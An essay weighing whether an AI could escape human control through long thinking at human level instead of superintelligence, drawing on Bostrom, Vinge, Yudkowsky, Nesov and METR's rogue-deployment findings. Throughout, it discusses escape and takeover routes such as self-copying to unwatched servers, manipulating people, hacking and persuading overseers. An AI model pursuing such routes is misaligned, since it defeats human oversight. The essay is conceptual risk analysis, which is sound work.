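# Does an AI need superintelligence to gain independence, or could long thinking be enough?

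## What the claim says and what its terms mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is independent when it can keep running and pursue its goals without human consent or help. People own the computers that AI systems run on, pay for the electricity and can usually switch the systems off. Researchers who study the risks of AI have long disagreed about how capable a system would have to be to become independent. In the most familiar accounts, the system is a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, and it outwits anyone who tries to stop it.

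The rival claim is that a system could gain independence without superintelligence, thinking no better or faster than a capable person, if it thought for long enough. Unlike a person planning an escape, who has to sleep, forgets things and grows old, a program might work for years without a break on how to copy itself to a machine that nobody watches, how to pay for that machine and whom to persuade. It might eventually find what a superintelligence would have found in an afternoon. An argument for this claim has to hold speed, numbers and quality of thought at human levels and increase only the length of the thinking. Otherwise one of the other three may explain the system's success.

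### The origin of "independence gaining AGI"

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The phrase "independence gaining AGI" comes from Josh Cogliati, a programmer who writes on the internet forum LessWrong as jrincayc. In one comment, he used it for an accident in which a general AI arises and escapes the people who made it. He was "fairly certain" that such an accident was possible by 2010, and thought it might have been possible by about 1985. He gave no argument for the dates and said a real explanation would take a much longer post.

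His fuller treatment, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, starts from nuclear engineering. People can use uranium safely because a whole field, criticality safety, deals with the conditions under which a chain reaction starts. Computing has no such field. Cogliati suggested that, if it had one, its central tool might be a function of this kind:

AGIT(architecture, time, flops, memory) = true or false

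Architecture is the type of processor, time is how long the machine runs, flops is how many arithmetic operations it performs per second, and memory is how much it can store. The value is true if a machine with those resources could "take off" into an AGI. Cogliati worried about an AGI that has no ethics and that nobody controls. He listed three ways such a system could escape: manipulating people, manipulating its physical surroundings, or taking over other computers, as viruses have done for decades.

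Nobody knows how to compute AGIT. Cogliati thought that knowing its value for only some machines would still be useful, and he guessed two values. For a machine like the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, he guessed false for every running time, because its memory is too small for fluent language or useful simulation. For one of the ten largest supercomputers of 2023, given one year, he guessed true. The second guess relies on a rough estimate that 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations per second) would be enough to emulate a human brain, and he put the supercomputer's speed at three times that.

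Time and flops are separate inputs, although their product is the number of operations performed. A machine running at sixty petaflops performs about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations in one year, and a machine a tenth as fast performs the same number in ten years. Cogliati did not settle whether AGIT has the same value for both machines, which is a simple case of the dispute about long thinking.

Elsewhere in the same post, he conflated speed with intelligence. He wrote that the same program would be about a million times smarter on Watson, IBM's 2011 machine, than on a Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s. By his figures, Watson has 500,000 times the arithmetic speed and about two million times the memory, so the million is a ratio of hardware capacity. A program that runs 500,000 times faster finishes sooner, but calling it smarter assumes part of what is in dispute.

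Cogliati therefore supplied the term and listed running time among the things that matter. In these posts he does not argue that long thinking can stand in for superintelligence. He comes closest in a later post, *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, where he treats preventing superintelligence and preventing AGI as different aims that require different limits on hardware. He thinks a good personal computer can probably run an AGI already, which would mean the danger starts well below superintelligence.

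### Three degrees of independence

Much of the disagreement about what independence requires comes from people having different states in mind.

The weakest kind of independence is acting without permission. Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a program that can take actions such as running commands) to repair some software, and the agent uses a password that nobody gave it. The agent has gone beyond its instructions, but its operators can still shut it down, and it relies on them for everything.

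A system reaches the second degree when it continues to run without consent. The simplest case is a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. None of those models was a superintelligence, so reaching the bottom of the second degree probably does not require one. Serious disagreement begins over keeping such a deployment running once people are looking for it, which is much harder than starting one. Even a system that managed this would still depend on power stations that people run and chips that people make.

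At the third degree, a system needs no humans. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls this a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, with their supporting machinery, could keep copying themselves if every person died. She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she proposed measuring how close AIs are to self-sufficiency by how many people a given population of them would still need, and by whether those people would have to be experts or could simply follow directions through an earpiece. Cotra and Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about how small the number could get.

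Arguments about what independence requires concern different degrees of it. People who say it requires superintelligence mostly mean the third degree and the upper part of the second, where a system has to survive opposition from people who know about it and want it gone. The case for long thinking is strongest below that level, where a system needs one good plan and enough time to find it. The case for numbers and physical self-sufficiency concerns the third degree. Whether a slow thinker would have enough time is a question about the second degree, because people who can still switch a system off also decide how long it runs. Oversight thresholds, the measured levels at which extra rules begin to apply, have to take effect at the first degree or early in the second, while operators can still enforce them. Whether extra steps can make up for lower intelligence, and whether long runs stay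 coherent, matters at every degree.

A related phrase, "loss of control", is common in policy writing, but its definition varies. According to a summary in *All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, some definitions are based on the loss of reliable direction or oversight, and others on having no clear path back to control. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes a scale that ranks events by how severe and lasting they are. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as bad as human extinction.

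That scale measures harm, while degrees of independence measure how far a system has stopped needing anyone's consent or help. A system can rank high on one and low on the other. An agent that hides on a rented server and does little else has reached the second degree of independence but caused almost no harm. A faulty system in charge of a power grid might cause a disaster with no independence at all, since its operators could turn it off as soon as they understood the fault.

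### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. He divided superintelligence into three forms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

A speed superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like "multiple orders of magnitude". A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system in many very general fields. Firms and scientific communities also combine many intellects, but are much less capable. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Bostrom says its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of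 elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

A system that thinks for a very long time at human speed and quality fits none of these definitions. Running longer does not make it a speed superintelligence, because that definition concerns how fast a system works. Even fifty times human speed falls short of the multiple orders of magnitude the definition requires. The claim about long thinking therefore covers a case that Bostrom's scheme leaves out, and it does not rely on relabelling a fast machine as an ordinary one.

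Bostrom distinguished an intellect's "direct reach", what it can do as it is, from its "indirect reach", which includes whatever it could do after first building something better. He argued that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology for the other two. Present-day humanity also has that indirect reach, he added, if people eventually create a superintelligence. He saw no definite order in direct reach, though he thought quality superintelligence was the most capable "in some vague sense", since it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two.

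This makes it hard to classify a scenario in which a human-level system spends a long run designing a superintelligence and gets free only once the new system is working. Long thinking was enough to start the process, but the escape depended on a superintelligence. To show clearly that long thinking is enough, an advocate needs a case in which the original system gets free by its direct reach.

### Speed, length, numbers and quality

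*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The claim about long thinking adds a baker who is no better than the others but never stops baking.

Five quantities need separate names. Speed is how many steps of thought a system completes per hour of clock time. Calendar time is the time that passes in the world meanwhile. Thinking time is how much thinking the system does on one problem, counted in the hours a person would need for the same steps. For as long as the system is actually at work, these three obey a simple identity:

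thinking time = speed × calendar time

The remaining two, the number of copies and the quality of thought, do not appear in it.

A system that runs at one tenth of human speed, without pause, for ten years (87,600 hours) does 8,760 human-speed hours of thinking. That is about 4.4 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. A system that runs at fifty times human speed does the same amount in 175 hours, or about a week.

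| Thinker | Speed (human = 1) | Calendar time | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System without pause, slow | 0.1 | 10 years | 8,760 hours |
| Person working 2,000 hours a year | 1 | 4.4 years | 8,760 hours |
| System without pause, human speed | 1 | 1 year | 8,760 hours |
| System without pause, fast | 50 | 7.3 days | 8,760 hours |

Thinking for longer and thinking faster can thus produce the same total amount of thinking, but more happens in the world while the slower system works. Ten years give people plenty of time to notice the system, change its passwords or replace its hardware, while a week gives them little.

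The slow system also took more than twice as long as the person did. Running without a break gives it about 4.4 times the hours of an ordinary working year, which does not make up for being ten times slower. If the claim is about thinking for longer than any person can, a fairer target is a whole career, say forty years of 2,000 hours, or 80,000 hours. A system running nonstop at human speed would reach that total in a little over nine years. At fifty times human speed it would take 67 days, and at one tenth of human speed about 91 years.

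*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which an emulated brain running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. By the same identity, eight hours at that speed equal eight million hours at human speed, which is 913 years of nonstop work or 4,000 years at a human worker's 2,000 hours a year.

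Fifty-two copies running at human speed do about 8,700 hours of work between them in a week, nearly the total in the table, but no single line of thought among them is longer than 168 hours. Whether that matters depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5* notes that adding copies helps only where the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time, and that communication between the parts takes effort. One person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner.

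Quality of thought, meaning how good each step is, has no agreed unit. Twice the speed or twice the time has a clear meaning, but it is far from obvious what doubling the quality of a mind would mean, a difficulty also mentioned in the same notes. The identity can show that two systems have each done 8,760 hours of thinking, but not whether either had an idea good enough for it to gain independence.

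## The case that independence requires superintelligence

People who think independence requires superintelligence usually believe that the quality of a mind limits what it can discover, however long it runs. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight, clearly expecting that it would not.

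### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used the dog to distinguish two ways a mind could surpass ours. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but faster. A strongly superhuman mind is better in some further way, which he admitted was hard to describe. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

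The example also works without the speedup. A dog that lived a thousand years at normal speed would do the same amount of thinking, and would probably gain no more human insight.

Yet in the same passage Vinge says that a weakly superhuman mind could escape. He was answering Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The prisoner thinks faster than the masters but no better, so by Vinge's account escape does not require strong superhumanity.

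The prisoner does think far faster than the masters. At that ratio, ten years of planning take just over five minutes of the masters' time, whereas a prisoner who thought at normal speed would give them the full ten years to respond. Vinge also thought it "far-fetched" that anyone would build a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain and accept that it ran very slowly. He expected the software to take many false starts, and the hardware to be substantially more powerful than a brain by the time the software worked.

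### An advantage over everyone else combined

An escaped system also has to survive if people try to stop it. Bostrom's standard for the hardest version of this problem is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The lead required depends on the competition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*.

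Bostrom measured an AI's skills against the rest of the world in the same way. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series of reading-group notes as *Superintelligence 5*, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In the takeover scenario the notes summarise, the AI improves itself until it has these powers, and only then plans in secret and escapes if it needs to.

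One human-level mind falls far short of that standard. Humanity's eight billion or so people add about eight billion person-years of experience every year, while a system running at human speed adds one. Even if the system fitted a thousand extra years of thinking into a single year, people would still gain about eight million times as much experience.

This count exaggerates the opposition, because people spend most of those years on sleep, housework and jobs that have nothing to do with AI, and they share little of what they learn. Comparing a system with all of humanity makes sense if the whole world knows about it and opposes it, but is much less relevant if the system only has to get past the staff of one data centre. Ten security staff, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need more than four centuries to match a thousand years of nonstop thinking.

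Estimates based on money support a similar conclusion. Participants in the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement was too strong, since a project might steal what it needed or concentrate on one crucial part of the economy.

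Joshua Fox raised a possible historical counterexample in the same discussion. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Other participants answered that European diseases and large numbers of local allies explained much of the Spaniards' success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could also recruit human factions. Nobody suggested that the Spaniards won because they were more intelligent. The case shows that a small group can win without greater intelligence, but the Spaniards brought weapons and ships that a whole civilisation had developed, and a lone AI would have to get the equivalent.

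Bostrom also asked what an AI would need if nobody opposed it. He imagined a "wise singleton", an agent that has no rivals or internal conflicts and is patient and careful about threats to its existence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, such an agent appears to need only a low level of ability to take over much of the accessible universe, and human intelligence is enough. Anyone who says that independence requires superintelligence therefore has to explain why opponents make such a difference.

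This is partly because opponents can use time too. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Bostrom's main argument for a decisive strategic advantage rests on a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or hours. Institutions would then have no time to react.

### Better plans and extra hours

In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, the software engineer Steve Newman offers a model of why a better mind might achieve in a week what a weaker one cannot achieve in years. He describes a complex task as a tree of smaller tasks, which a worker keeps dividing until each one takes a single intuitive step. A less able worker may choose a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the whole job takes four times as long.

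Large projects have many more than two levels of planning, and the losses at each level multiply. If a weaker mind took twice as long at each of ten levels, it would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as long overall, or about a thousand years to do a year's work for the better mind. The ten levels are only an illustration, but they show how a modest difference in skill could use up all the extra time in Vinge's example.

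Newman illustrates the value of a good plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour. A fly goes back and forth between their front wheels at 15 miles per hour until the cyclists meet. How far does the fly travel?

The laborious method follows each leg of the flight. The fly and the oncoming bicycle approach each other at 25 miles per hour, so the fly covers 20 × 15/25 = 12 miles before they meet. By then the bicycles are 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original distance, so each leg is a fifth as long as the one before:

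12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 12 × 5/4 = 15 miles

The quick method is to notice that the bicycles meet after one hour, in which time the fly covers 15 miles. This avoids summing an infinite series.

According to a well-known story, someone gave the puzzle to the mathematician John von Neumann, who answered immediately. When the questioner assumed von Neumann knew the trick, he said he had summed the series. Newman was not sure what this implied for his theory. It seems to help the other side, because summing the series is the long method, and a slower person could also have used it to get the answer of 15 miles, given more time.

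The argument for superintelligence depends more on another of Newman's observations, that some workers cannot complete a sufficiently difficult task at all, than on multiplied delays. A person who can neither remember nor work out how to sum the series, for example, will never finish the long solution to the puzzle. Delays never make a task impossible, however large they are, so if minds differed only in their delays, enough time would always make up for lower quality.

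Scientific discovery does not clearly show which kind of limit matters more. Newman reports that physicists generally think somebody else would eventually have found special relativity, but that without Einstein general relativity might have come much later. Even that would have been a delay, which more time can make up. But a whole profession would have spent that extra time, with many physicists trying different ideas and correcting one another.

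### What experts can do that novices cannot

Research on human expertise shows more directly how careful thinking can fail outright. Kaj Sotala reviewed this research in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* to judge how far AI might surpass people. Novices tend to work carefully through the options and "often do poorly regardless", because they don't know which facts matter. Experts have built up mental representations, which are structured knowledge of what usually happens and what to look for, so they often see immediately what to do.

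One of Sotala's examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. Sotala thinks the lieutenant might have worked this out by reasoning if he had had more time, but he did not have that time in a burning house.

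The research does not settle how much extra time would help a novice. Sotala cites no experiment that gave novices more time on the same problem and measured how far they caught up with experts. Novices also become experts through practice, so part of the gap is experience, which a long-running system could gain.

But practice helps only with good feedback. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experienced members perform well or badly. It puts chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters in the first group and intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers in the second. Intelligence analysts often face unique situations and never learn whether they were right, so they can work for decades without improving much.

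A system planning to escape would face problems of both sorts. In an early preprint of the same paper, Sotala suggests that an AI could master software security and mathematics largely without interacting with the outside world, apart from looking for relevant material. Long thinking should work well for these subjects. Predicting how particular people will react to an escape is closer to an intelligence analyst's job, and a failed attempt might end the run before the system could learn from it. Sotala also notes in the preprint that some people keep learning from experience after others have stopped. This is better evidence for a limit on long thinking than the gap between novices and experts, because the people who stop improving already have the experience.

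### Superintelligence as the expected route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think it is a mistake to compare an AI with a single person. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that AIs "can be dramatically more capable than any human". One sufficiently capable system might then do the work of many people, so comparing person-years would be misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use human computers, robots and laboratories until it can build replacements.

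Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be the route to independence, but this does not show that it is the only one. They mention that AIs might instead succeed through large numbers, and estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. They do not put much weight on comparing instances with people, but think large numbers would be easy to obtain if they turned out to matter. *AI could defeat all of us combined* likewise allows for "merely human-level" AI that wins by rivalling humanity in population and resources. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that humans started "naked on the savannah" and built a technological civilisation without being very smart, though this took many generations and humans faced no opponent more intelligent than themselves.

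Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason why superintelligence might come first even if independence does not strictly require it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a new kind of AI, modelled on how the brain learns, will replace today's language models. He guesses that once this AI does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. If he is right, a human-level system would have little chance to think for decades before a much better system existed.

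But Byrnes also expects AI systems to be able to survive without people almost as soon as AGI exists. He expects the world to already have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs at human speed, which makes this more plausible to him. In that scenario the systems could survive largely because there are so many of them, and no individual system would need to be superintelligent.

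### Whether the dog analogy applies to a human-level mind

A dog has no language and can't reason about arbitrary subjects, so it can't read a textbook, write down a half-finished idea or decide to learn chemistry because its plan requires it. A human-level AI could do all of these, so a thousand years of thinking might greatly change what it can do. The dog example makes it plausible that no amount of time would close some gaps between minds, but it gives no reason to think that such a gap lies just above human ability.

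The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related objection in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He compared the jump from dogs to people with the jump from finite automata to Turing machines. However long it runs, a finite automaton, which is a simple computer with a fixed amount of memory, cannot check whether all the brackets match in texts of every length, because some texts have more open brackets than it can keep track of. A Turing machine can do this because its memory is unlimited. There is no similar jump to a more powerful class of computer, since beyond a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, only slower or faster. Aaronson suggested that people might follow a far superior mind in "extreme slow motion". Some advocates of long thinking go further and hold that a person could in principle understand any explanation.

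Defenders can reply that being able to simulate a superintelligence in principle is of little practical use. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program, but somebody would first have to write the program, and the calculation might take longer than the Earth will last. Vinge allowed that a "cleverly rewired" dog might do better at high speed, but the improvement would come from whoever did the rewiring, and more years of thinking would not produce it.

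Another answer is that people may lack mental abilities as dogs lack language. *Superintelligence 5* explains quality superintelligence partly by comparing people who have certain cognitive capabilities with people who don't. It also suggests a research project to list possible talents that no human has. Until someone identifies such a talent and shows that escape depends on it, this remains a possibility rather than evidence.

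Differences among people are some evidence that quality still matters above the threshold. Sotala's preprint describes a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. About 1% of the general population had earned patents. Among people in the top 1% of ability, the share was 3.8% for the lowest quarter and 7.5% for the highest, and it was 19% in a separate group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level. All of these people had language and general reasoning. But the study compares careers of ordinary length, and more years might make up for a lower rate of invention.

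## The case that long thinking is enough

People who think long thinking could be enough can accept everything Vinge said about the dog. They hold that humans have already passed the point where such gaps between minds arise, and that any mind past it mainly needs time. Their argument has four premises:

1. A human-level general reasoner can, given time, understand and invent whatever humans can.
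2. An AI does not have to age, tire or retire.
3. What humanity would discover in a century is therefore within the reach of one such AI.
4. That knowledge would be enough for the AI to become independent.

Most of the support comes from writers who were arguing about something else. The physicist David Deutsch defends the first premise, although he rejects the fear of AI that usually goes with the conclusion. Bostrom supports the second, and his idea of indirect reach supports the third. A short story by Yudkowsky and an argument by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov support the third and fourth.

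### Whether all general minds have the same range

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything any mind can. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation and that universal computers can emulate one another, which Aaronson also noted. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, both of which technology can increase.

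Deutsch wanted to reassure people who feared that AGIs would be to us as we are to insects. Advocates of long thinking apply his argument in the other direction, reasoning that if all general minds have the same range, a human-level AI can reach any idea that a human or a superintelligence can.

In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch disagrees with the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains have special hardware for it. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain only exchanges signals and chemicals with the other parts. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person who lacked the part could have it added. So no gap has to be permanent. But the person closes the gap by getting the device, and more years of thinking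 would supply it only if they led the person to invent it.

In an American literacy survey, 21 to 24% of adults were at the lowest level, unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that for so many people, the obstacle must be software, meaning what they know and want, rather than the hardware of their brains. For example, someone may say he would like to speak Mandarin but never want it enough to learn. Patel thought hardware was the simpler explanation, since identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured cause, such as how adults treat a child at a certain age, might produce the same pattern.

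Whoever is right about the twins, most people live for decades without coming close to discovering quantum computing. The first premise is therefore plausible only for an AI that resembles the people who make discoveries in knowledge and interests as well as general ability.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory is a harder problem for the premise. He believes early humans had brains capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures punished any departure from custom. He also expects a mind whose creativity is forced into a "monomaniacal channel" to be worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and a program that spends centuries on its own escape fits that description. If he is right, a long thinker would have to be free to change its methods and interests, and it might then lose interest in escaping.

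Memory also limits what long thinking can do. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People have finite memories and cannot wipe and reload their brains, so some theories may be too large for them to hold, however long they think. An AI could save notes to a disk, as people do on paper, but it would then need more storage as well as more time.

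Some writers go further than Deutsch and say that what people call superintelligence is only ordinary intelligence with better equipment. On this view, a machine with more speed, memory and copies performs the same mental operations as a person, just as a crane and a person both lift things. One argument for this view is that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner, given enough time, so no idea is permanently out of reach. But following an explanation is much easier than finding it. A good student who can learn general relativity in a year or two might not have discovered it in a thousand. The equipment view also supports the case for long thinking less than it seems to, because it attributes a machine's advantage partly to extra speed and copies, which long thinking has to do without.

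Yudkowsky and Soares agree that there is a threshold but are unsure where it lies for machines. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, another page of their book's online supplement, they guess that at least one important boundary separates today's AIs from AIs that could develop varied technologies of their own, like the boundary between chimpanzees and humans. They compare this to the threshold in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average but explodes if each produces 1.02.

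The same numbers show what extra time is worth on each side of the boundary. At 0.98, a single neutron leads to only 50 neutrons in total, counting itself, however long anyone waits:

1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50

At 1.02 the total has no limit. If ideas lead to further ideas in a similar way, a system just below the boundary would eventually stop producing new ones while a system just above it would continue, although the two might look almost the same in a short test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their wider argument does not depend on such a boundary and that machines may not have one.

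### One mind and a century of discovery

The second premise is the least controversial. Machines already have superhuman "stamina", as Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). *Superintelligence 5* says designers could make digital hardware more reliable and longer-lasting than brains, and asks readers to imagine a world where people could live indefinitely by replacing worn parts. Each generation of human researchers spends its first twenty-odd years learning some of what the last one knew, while a mind that lasted would have to do this only once.

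But durable hardware does not guarantee that a line of thought stays sound for centuries, or that the owners keep paying for it. Deutsch points out that an AI that copies itself has to share its resources with the copy, because a running copy needs hardware, and this also applies to backups.

Bostrom's indirect reach seems to imply the third premise, but it has no time limit. If humanity could eventually build a superintelligence, as he thought, and one human-level mind has the same indirect reach as humanity, then that mind could eventually build one too. But two minds can have the same indirect reach even if one needs a week and the other needs longer than civilisation lasts.

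Humanity also does far more work in a century than one mind could, even if only a thousand researchers matter to a particular discovery. At 2,000 hours a year each, those researchers would put in 200 million hours over the century. One mind running nonstop at human speed would need almost 23,000 years to put in as many.

Some evidence suggests that this comparison is too harsh. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported counting significant advances in science and technology using four different lists. He found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hardly depended on the number of scientists. Goetz blamed the way science is organised, since scientists can read only so many papers and most discoveries go unnoticed. A single mind that remembered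 everything it had worked out would avoid much of this waste, so it might need far less than 23,000 years to make a century's worth of discoveries.

Other participants thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of these participants had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking graphene, boron nitride and more graphene, attaching wires in exact positions and then destroying the material underneath without leaving a flaw. If this explains the decline, a lone thinker would face the same rising difficulty with at most one pair of hands, and longer thinking could not replace the physical work.

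### Stories and arguments about very long thinking

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about what a civilisation could learn from very little data. The average IQ on the story's Earth is 140. One day the stars start changing brightness, one star every second, and in about a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits. People work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a space with more dimensions than ours. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that, and by then physicists have a decent theory of how the objects move.

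The senders are rather dim aliens, and humanity becomes fairly sure that its own universe is a simulation on one of their computers. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. The humans pretend to be stupid, study the aliens' psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. Then the humans get an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into tiny machines that the humans can use to act in the aliens' world. This all takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion human years.

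Those figures make the humans about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. The humans are also smarter, according to the story's last line, and a hundred million of them are born during the long wait, so the story does not isolate the effect of time.

In Yudkowsky's story, the hardware melts whenever anyone on Earth tries to build a powerful AI. He added this to keep humans in the plot, but it also means they escape without first building a superintelligence, which makes the story more useful here than he may have intended.

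The story is fiction, and readers disagree about the science behind it. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. One reader came to regard such ideas as close to nonsense. Another thought a programmer with some mathematics and a good computer could manage the first few steps, given enough time. That view is closer to the claim about long thinking than anything in the story.

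In an exchange on LessWrong, Nesov considered AIs that people might really build: the first ones able to do AI research without getting permanently stuck. They would think much faster than people but would not have to be superintelligent. He focuses on serial speed, the rate at which one step of thought can follow another, because new theory builds on earlier theory. He estimates how long humans would have taken to reach a result, then divides that time by how many times faster the AIs think. At 200 times human speed, a century of theoretical work would take six months.

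He expected the AIs to spend their first months improving their own tools and training. They would then know enough to build specialised AI tools for biotechnology, which they could use to grow physical infrastructure that doubled in hours. He wrote that humanity would be helpless by then, "even if there is still no superintelligence".

Others in the exchange expected diminishing returns. Chess programs gain less and less from each extra unit of thinking time, and experiments may deliver data at a fixed rate however fast the AIs think. Nesov replied that even diminishing returns can leave a huge gap. Theory from 2110 might be only slightly more impressive than theory from 2100, but both would be far beyond the theory of 2030, and anyone who had either in 2031 would have an enormous lead. One critic agreed that history would speed up but expected something more like the Second World War, with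 several great powers racing one another, than a sudden victory for one system.

Nesov's argument supports more thinking, but all of the extra thinking comes from speed. If the AIs ran at human speed, they would get the theory of 2110 in 2110, when everybody else would have it too. He also expected the AIs to improve the quality of their thinking along the way, so it would not stay at a human level.

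Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also does a very large amount of thinking. It runs on 200,000 processors for 16 hours, and each processor produces a hundred units of thought per second, for a total of more than a trillion. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as much, at one English word per unit, 200 words a minute and 16 hours a day.

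Most of the 14,000 years comes from the number of processors rather than from long thinking in the strict sense. Each processor produces 5.76 million units, which the same person could get through in 480 hours, or 30 of those 16-hour days. Sable's night of work is therefore equivalent to 200,000 separate people each thinking for a month, though Sable may do better than they would because its processors share memories.

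People who imagine an AI thinking for a very long time nearly always imagine it being fast or running as many copies too, which may not be a coincidence. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that AI systems already write prose and code far faster than people. It argues that there is no reason for this advantage to disappear once AI can do everything the smartest humans can. So a system able to do a century's worth of human thinking could probably do it quickly. This makes escape through some combination of time and speed more plausible, but a system that escaped that way would not show that time alone was enough.

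### From knowledge to independence

The fourth premise requires knowledge to turn into power. It gets some support from Bostrom's view that human intelligence would be enough for a patient agent with no opponents, but an escaping AI would have opponents. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The same doubt applies to knowledge. A person who had privately worked out in 1926 how to make a transistor would still have needed someone to supply pure enough germanium.

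For this reason, both Yudkowsky's story and Nesov's scenario include a way to act on the world. In the story, an alien mixes the vials, and in Nesov's scenario, the AIs build biotechnology. An AI that started with enough access might not need new knowledge. HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has fairly ordinary intelligence but can kill most of the crew because it controls their life support.

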